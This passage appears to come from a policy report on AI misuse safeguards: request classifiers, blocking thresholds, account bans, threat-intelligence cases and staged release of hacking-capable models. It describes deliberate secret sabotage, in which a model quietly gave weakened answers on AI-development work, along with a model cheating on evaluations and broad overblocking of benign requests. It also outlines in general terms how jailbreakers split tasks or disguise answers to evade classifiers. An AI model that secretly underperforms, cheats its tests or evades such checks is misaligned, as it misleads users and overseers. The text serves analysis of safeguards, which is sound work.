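Most people who use a public AI model have not been vetted the way the hospital analyst was. The provider can still check each of their requests, block some, and review weeks of use for signs of misuse.

### From a request to a closed account

If someone with an ordinary account asks Claude Fable 5.2 to write a program that breaks into a clinic's booking website, the model may refuse because Anthropic has trained it to decline dangerous requests. Separate classifiers also check the request and everything else the model reads, such as files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that text in an attached document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

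When a classifier fires, the app tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model. Hacking requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and risky biology requests go to Opus 5. Both models have their own safeguards and may also refuse. But if someone tries to extract Fable's hidden reasoning, which competitors could use for distillation, no model answers.

These classifiers have to be fast and use little compute because the user is waiting. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes slower, more powerful classifiers that review conversations afterwards. They run too late to block an answer, but they can reveal that people are using a new jailbreak. Anthropic said it could often adjust its real-time classifiers in response within 1 to 10 days.

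Investigators look into the most suspicious accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, their leads come from detection software, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts and may also alert the authorities, other AI companies and victims.

Some reports to outside bodies are routine. Anthropic's software scans users' uploads for images of child sexual abuse, partly by comparing them with digital fingerprints of known images. In the second half of 2025, the company reported 5,005 items to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

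### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request on how likely it is to be harmful, and the provider blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more misuse but also more legitimate work.

Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, h the harm done by answering a malicious request, and c the cost of blocking a legitimate one. On average, answering costs p × h and blocking costs (1 − p) × c. Blocking is therefore better when

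p > c / (c + h)

If answering a malicious request is 999 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the provider should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. A more capable model can do more harm, so its threshold should be lower. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model also justifies a lower threshold, because a legitimate user who gets a slightly worse answer loses less than one who gets no answer. If this makes blocking a legitimate request a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000.

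No provider can measure these harms precisely, so companies sort requests into broad categories. Anthropic uses four categories for requests to Fable 5 that involve computer security.

| Category | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Turning a software flaw into a working attack | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
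| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls them its safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material that is unlikely to be dangerous.

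Anthropic argued that the bypass Amazon's researchers found, which led to the government's order in June, was of this minor kind. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and demonstrate an attack on one. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic retrained the classifier anyway before Fable returned in July. The new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% rate applies only to the reported technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles unreported ones.

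Anthropic's initial restrictions were even broader in biology. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question, and a journalist who asked "What is protein?" got an answer from the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic explained that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

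In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figure for how many the classifier misses. Virology, toxicology and drug design remain blocked for ordinary users, although vetted scientists can apply for looser limits.

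Wide margins also make a model harder for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, it did one or the other with every question, so the testers learned nothing about Fable's own ability.

### When almost every user is honest

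Monitoring has the same problem with false alarms as vetting, but on a much larger scale. Suppose 100 out of 10 million sessions are malicious, and a check flags 99% of malicious sessions and 1% of honest ones. It will flag 99 malicious sessions and about 100,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 will be correct.

A provider can reduce false alarms by sending flagged sessions to another check instead of blocking them immediately. If each further check is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, the number of false alarms falls quickly.

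| Sessions still flagged | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After one check | 99 | 99,999 |
| After two | 98 | 1,000 |
| After three | 97 | 10 |

After three checks, about nine in ten flags are correct, and the provider has missed only three malicious sessions. But the errors of real checks aren't independent. All three may flag a student's homework on computer viruses. If the second check wrongly flags 20% of the honest sessions that reach it, instead of 1%, about 20,000 honest sessions remain flagged.

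If each check can instead block a request on its own, the system catches more attacks but also blocks more honest requests. Suppose the model's training and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks, independently. Only 1% of attacks then get past both. But if each also wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests, together they block about 2%. Providers therefore use several separate barriers to catch more misuse, and several steps within a barrier to limit false alarms.

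*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier of this kind that Anthropic built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first step is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes as it writes, so it takes almost no extra computation. The probe averages its score over successive words, so one alarming word isn't enough to trigger it. If the average is too high, a separate classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The researchers found that the mistakes of the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, which is why the combination works well.

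The system ran in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. An earlier version, published in 2025, had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs. The new system used about a fortieth as much computing as an intermediate version that applied one large classifier to all traffic.

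At those rates, 10 million requests would lead to 550,000 closer checks and 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 refusals under the earlier version. Nobody knows how many of the refused requests were malicious. If only 100 of the 10 million requests were malicious, at least 4,900 of the refusals would be mistakes.

Fable 5's classifiers interrupt people far more often. Anthropic said at launch that they fired in less than 5% of sessions on average (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Fable's classifiers cover more subjects and a session can contain many requests. At a rate of 5%, 10 million sessions would include 500,000 interrupted sessions.

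A mistaken ban can do more harm than a mistaken block, because an honest user can lose months of work rather than just some time. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for every kind of violation, including use from countries it doesn't serve. It received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3% of those appealed. That percentage isn't a reliable estimate of how many bans were mistaken, because fewer than 4% of banned users appealed. Some of those who didn't appeal may have had no defence, and others may not have thought it was worth the trouble.

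### Getting past the checks

Some jailbreaks disguise a request, and others get the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier doesn't recognise it. A classifier that reads only the answer can miss coded language that makes sense only alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues' system reads the question and answer together. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one method that got detailed answers to most of the eight test questions, but none that worked on all eight.

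Getting past the classifier can also make the model less useful. When the researchers applied two methods of doing this to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive bad advice. But the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find a method that reduces the model's performance less.

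Skilled people can get past classifiers if they have enough time. In a public challenge that Anthropic held to test earlier classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours each on average. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards protect less well against someone who needs only a little help, because that person doesn't need a jailbreak that works on every question.

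Anthropic and several partners have drafted a severity scale to help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first. A jailbreak scores higher if it lets an attacker do more than existing tools allow, works on more kinds of task, takes less effort to use and is easier to find. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects it.

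An attacker can also do without a jailbreak by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. One Iranian user, whom Anthropic later banned, was building software to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions. Many of these tasks looked like ordinary web development.

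Misuse is harder to detect when the task is split between providers, because each company sees only its own part. A Chinese app studio used Claude to write messages for fake dating profiles, another company's model to suggest replies for its paid human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. Anthropic saw the whole scheme only after an investigation, then shared its findings with the other companies.

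### What Anthropic's investigators found

These two cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic had described a suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude to carry out cyberattacks with little human direction. By September 2026, it had found criminals and lone activists working in much the same way.

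A French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. The activist ran the campaign for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The requests appeared to Anthropic to come from the customers who owned the keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used another stolen key for about three weeks.

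The dating studio used fake profiles to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks in April 2026. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled, sometimes even when users said they were seriously ill. Only someone who could see how the whole business worked could detect the deception.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic closed the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

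Anthropic sometimes noticed misuse because a safeguard had worked. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute, which aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't allege that the scientists intended harm, since the same research could help people design vaccines.

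Outsiders provided some of the leads. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence in Africa, led Anthropic to an account used to write Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic can also catch some propaganda campaigns early, because people use Claude to plan them before publishing anything. The company banned an account behind about 70 fake news websites before the sites had attracted many real readers.

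### What the reports can't show

Threat reports describe only misuse that the company found. If a report contains twice as many cases as the last one, misuse may have doubled, or the investigators may have become better at finding it. Anthropic also chooses its most notable cases for its reports, so they aren't a representative sample. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but these were only the ones it knew enough about to study in detail.

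Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models. That could mean the stronger safeguards worked, that attackers found older models good enough, or that Anthropic missed the cases. There is some evidence that the safeguards worked. A researcher who was planning to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers on the better models limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates these models gave mostly clerical help.

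A company can estimate how much misuse its monitoring misses by staging some itself. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would run its monitoring software on the accounts of people it pays to find jailbreaks, and check how many of them the software flagged. If it flagged 80 of 100 successful testers, that would suggest a miss rate of about 20%, although criminals may hide more carefully than testers do. Outsiders would learn more from a published miss rate than from another list of cases.

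Outsiders can't easily check whether companies do what they promise, either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. Many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

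### Privacy and stored conversations

A provider has to keep records of tasks to link those spread over several sessions or accounts. Many business customers had arranged for Anthropic to delete their data as soon as it had answered. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for Fable and Mythos models and kept the data for 30 days. The chikungunya platform had used a service without data retention to hide what its customers were asking, which shows why Anthropic was worried.

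Many businesses found it hard to use the models on these terms, especially in regulated industries such as banking. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after businesses objected. In August, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring misuse without keeping customers' data.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans them for patterns of misuse and sends warnings to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without data retention.

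This should work well when a thief has stolen a company's key or an employee is misusing the model, because the company wants to know about it. It would work badly if the customer were a front for criminals, because the criminals would receive the warnings about themselves. Anthropic therefore still has to vet the organisations that use it. People with personal accounts don't have this option, and Anthropic was already keeping their conversations.

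### Restrictions users aren't told about

Users see a notice when Fable 5 blocks a hacking or biology request. At launch, the model also gave deliberately weakened answers, without telling users, when they asked for help with developing frontier AI, such as work on the systems used to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed this restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

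AI researchers, including some who usually support Anthropic on safety, accused the company of secret sabotage. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same kind of research while limiting others' use of it. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests now go openly to a weaker model.

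In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes longer. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. Probing is a serious concern. In the chemical weapons challenge, people needed at least 40 rounds of feedback to get past one of the later questions. Someone who can't tell whether an answer is genuine loses that feedback.

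But honest users lose it too. A researcher whose experiment fails might spend weeks looking for an error the model introduced on purpose. A user who doesn't know about a false alarm can't report it, so the company is slower to correct its classifier. And once people know that a model sometimes secretly gives worse answers, they have reason to doubt its answers on other subjects.

Anthropic has since begun to discourage probing more openly, by charging for requests that its classifiers block in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, even if the user gets no answer. Honest users therefore pay for some requests that are blocked by mistake, though Anthropic says it chose these categories because they have the fewest false alarms.

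## How long a restricted capability stays restricted

Even if vetting, classifiers and bans all work, approved users have exclusive access to a capability only until someone makes an equivalent available to everyone else. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best case to study, because outside testers measured both its lead and how soon other models caught up.

### Four ways to catch up

A rival company may develop a restricted capability independently. Three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a model that could match it in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes its hacking ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Every leading company wants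 these improvements for ordinary programming, so several were likely to develop a similar hacking ability whether or not they meant to.

Training also gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Suppose a developer can afford only 1/R of the computing the leader used. It has to wait t years, where

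6ᵗ = R, so t = ln R / ln 6

For a 100-fold fall in cost, t is 4.61 / 1.79, or about 2.6 years.

Most serious rivals don't start that far behind. One with a tenth of the leader's computing power would wait about 15 months, and one with a third would wait only about seven. The sixfold figure also doesn't account for chips getting cheaper. A follower can concentrate on one skill, as Z.ai did when it rewarded GLM 5.3 for finding security flaws, and it knows from the start that the goal is reachable.

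A competitor may also be able to learn from the leader's model directly, through distillation. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Because both accounts rest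 on anonymous sources, it is hard to say how much distillation sped up the Chinese companies' progress.

Withholding a model makes it harder to distil because rivals can't query it and collect its answers. Just Security accepts that restricting Mythos might slow Chinese developers down, but argues that it "only buys time". Some of that protection ended in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the guarded version of Mythos 5.

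Stealing a model's weights would in principle be the fastest route to a restricted capability, since the thief would not have to wait at all, but it is also the route with the least public evidence behind it. CSIS's *Who Pays?* casts doubt on whether Anthropic can keep its models secure, and cites reports of unauthorised use of Mythos and a leak of Claude source code, but neither incident was a theft of weights.

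### The gap between open and closed models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

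A gap measured like this grows by a day every day, then shrinks suddenly when someone publishes a stronger model. The 64 days matter more than the 93 to a company deciding whether to withhold a capability, because they are how long the closed model was available before an equivalent became public. Raschka starts counting only when the public can use the closed model, so if its developer has already kept it to selected partners for two months, those partners have had a head start of about four months.

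Other measurements give longer gaps, especially for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers models up to GLM-5.2, released in June. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap by the length of tasks models can complete.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, at K3.1 Pro's release | General | 64 days |
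| Epoch AI, average from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI estimated that the lag in hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and in December it judged that the newer, narrower gap had broadly held. Epoch AI's average lag in general ability grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four. None of these figures is precise enough for planning a release to the week.

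Some benchmarks may also overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes by accident, when the questions end up in its training data. Models can also cheat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when the testing company Irregular examined GLM-5.3, the model carried out multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations.

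Once the capability spreads, it also becomes cheaper to use. One long simulated attack cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit development, or writing a program that takes advantage of a known flaw. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months). On that trend, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, and GPT-5.5 was about four months short of that level. The intervals overlap, so the true difference could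 be much smaller.

On ExploitBench, Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2. Many people thought there was no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI traces part of the confusion to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was stronger. Several of the tests were also easier than ExploitBench, too easy to separate the two models, and both scored near the maximum.

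The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) results show roughly when other models catch up. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks. The model finished the 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The April version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and by June no other model had finished it.

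In July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the first network. K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger defences, though neither model finished the hardest one. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so K3.1 Pro has presumably caught up with that model too. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 211 days (just under seven months) after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 148 days after Mythos 5.

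In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). K3.1 Pro arrived near the early end of that range. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to 12 months.

By one account the window closed sooner. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on Anthropic's website in September, that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They meant GLM-5.3, released in August, which can build complete attacks without help. In their simulations, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making unguarded models look dangerous. The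 paper may also overstate how capable GLM-5.3 is. Barry estimates that it was level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, which for an August release would put it below Mythos Preview. The window therefore lasted between four and seven months, depending on how closely a model has to match Mythos Preview.

### Whether public models could have found the same flaws

If older models could already do what Mythos Preview did, restricting it did little to delay the capability's spread. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. This doesn't show that they match Mythos Preview, because a model that recognises a flaw when shown the right code might miss it among a million lines, or flag hundreds of harmless passages as well. The claim also covers only recognising flaws, whereas Mythos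 Preview's lead was clearest in exploiting them.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran a better test by trying Mythos Preview on their own code. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had reportedly already scanned it. A new model can't find flaws that people have already fixed, so the result is better evidence of how good the earlier tools were than of what Mythos Preview would find in neglected software.

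A more serious complication is that partners were offered up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more flaws simply because they searched harder. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both much better models and Mozilla's own much better techniques for steering them and filtering out bad reports. Nobody has published a comparison that gives an older model the same budget and techniques on the same code.

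Wiblin made an alarming video about Mythos Preview days after its announcement, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he describes himself as "50/50" on the question. Epoch AI's split verdict fits the evidence better. The model was a large advance in writing exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered, which saves the people who check its findings a great deal of time.

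### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic says about 50 organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The company had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures for those drop quickly at the stages that need human work.

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Found, on the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
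| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 went to maintainers unchecked, at their request. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some patches may have gone uncounted. But the work was also slow. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, check that no fix exists, write a report, and then find a maintainer, often a volunteer, with time to design a patch. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

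Companies that fix their own code had no shortage of maintainers, and they did much better. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy.

Mosk followed the large companies for longer, using public records up to the end of October to compare 13 Glasswing members with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules had already excluded. Members more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Independent researchers who had worked only on members' software reported 57% fewer flaws there. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, so some firms without the model benefited indirectly.

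The effect on attacks is less clear. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the members' disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws one year and 14 of 2,500 the next, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.56% even though they exploit just as many flaws. Mosk's result is good evidence that publishing so many flaws didn't help attackers, which was a real worry, but weaker evidence that Glasswing stopped attacks that were already happening.

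Its main benefit should come later, because a criminal who downloads K3.1 Pro this winter can't use a flaw that Microsoft fixed in the summer to attack customers who installed the fix. Mosk's data end days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so they can't be used to test this. They also don't show which customers installed which fixes.

Installing updates matters more than it used to, because attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and these attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 built attacks on six Firefox releases for about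 $1,000 per release, and that a victim only had to load a web page. A programme that produces thousands of fixes therefore gives attackers thousands of hints, and defenders benefit overall only if users get the updates before attackers can exploit the flaws.

### Gans's model of staged access

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs whatever it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one flaw to break in. Policy sets how long the bank has the AI model before the attacker does, and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

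More liability makes the bank search harder for flaws, but the attacker expects the repairs and hurries too. A flaw that will stay open for a year can wait, whereas one that the bank will probably fix next month is useless to the attacker unless the attacker finds it first. Some of the bank's extra effort therefore only offsets the attacker's. In an invented example, heavier liability makes the bank spend another 10 on defence, which would cut expected harm by 15 if the attacker did not react. If the attacker's haste reduces that saving to 7, the heavier liability costs 3 more than it saves. Partial liability can therefore be best even when the bank gets a head start.

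The attacker has no access to the model during the window, so the bank can use the time without a race. A longer window therefore justifies liability at least as heavy as a shorter one does, and in Gans's main case a long enough window makes full liability best. But everyone else has to wait for the model too, so a shorter window with lighter liability is better if wide availability is valuable enough.

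Depending on these costs, the best policy is to withhold the model, stage its release or release it at once. A much cruder calculation than Gans's, without liability or a hurrying attacker, shows how each can win. Suppose that immediate release would do 100 units of harm, that defenders remove a fifth of the remaining flaws in each month of exclusive access, and that harm falls in proportion. Each month of delay costs other users 8 units of benefit. The total cost of a window of T months is

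100 × 0.8ᵀ + 8T

With no window, the total loss is 100. It falls to about 75 at three months and 73 at five, then rises to 81 at eight, so five months is best. If each month of delay added a loss of 25, immediate release would be better, because the first month would prevent a loss of only 20. If the model's total benefits on immediate release were less than 73, never releasing it would be better.

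Slow repair doesn't necessarily call for a longer window, either. If defenders could remove only 5% of the flaws a month, the first month would gain 5 and lose 8, so a window wouldn't be worth having. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down needed more people to write patches, and a longer wait would have been a poor substitute. Gans similarly finds that when better AI improves both sides' ability to search, staged access becomes the best choice in more circumstances, but the best window doesn't necessarily get longer.

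The results depend on strong assumptions. Gans's policy analysis applies when the bank's initial exposure is small, which may not be true of a hospital that has neglected its software for years. Gans also assumes that the bank repairs the flaws it finds, while most organisations run software that somebody else has to fix. Making volunteer maintainers liable for harm would probably only reduce the number of volunteers.

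*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) adds the AI company as a third player, which commits to a release policy before the defender and the attacker respond. The company weighs everyone's welfare against its own revenue, so it may not choose the window that a regulator would. It may also have no choice, because a rival could publish an equivalent model first. If that happened after three months in the example above, keeping to the five-month plan would deprive users of another 16 units and prevent no harm.

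## Licensing and government approval of releases

A company that withholds a model for five months gains little if a rival publishes an equivalent after three. A government can prevent such a release, at least within its borders, by requiring every developer to get permission before releasing a powerful model, much as drug companies need approval for a new medicine. The United States has no AI licensing law, but in June 2026 its government decided when the public could use the best models of two companies.

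### What a licensing law has to settle

The best-known early proposal is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It notes that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards can fail after release, and that models spread quickly. It suggests safety standards, a register of developers and a way to enforce the rules, possibly through licences. Developers would have to assess risks before release, let outside experts examine their models, and monitor for new dangers afterwards.

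A law has to specify which models it covers, because no regulator can examine every model. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer knows this number before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. A test of what the model can do is a better guide, but nobody can run it until the model exists.

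The size of the company can also serve as a trigger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. A large company remains covered when a cheaper training method appears. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a proposal published in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

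Either government staff or private evaluators then have to examine the model. Government staff are independent of the developer, but there may not be enough experts among them. Private evaluators can provide that expertise, but a developer may shop around for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, in important cases, assign one at random from the best. The FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators instead of the models. An evaluator could lose its licence if it approved a model that turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning.

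The standard for examiners in the FRONTIER Act is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $2 billion but might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. It would pass if the chance of the disaster were 1%, an expected loss of $1 billion, but fail if the chance were 3%, an expected loss of $3 billion. Examiners have no test that could reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

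Developers that violate the rules need to face a penalty. Anthropic lists fines, a ban on releasing more models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Such limits have no effect once a developer has published a model's weights, so a law that covers open-weight models has to apply before release.

The developer needs a way to appeal. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could require the agency to ask a court for every remedy, or let it act at once against an imminent danger, with its order lapsing unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could also limit the agency to acting on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of serious risk, and not on its own assessment. That would protect developers from an arbitrary official, but it would also prevent the agency from acting on a danger it had noticed if the developer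 and the evaluator had both missed it.

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one.

### Checks on customers who rent computing

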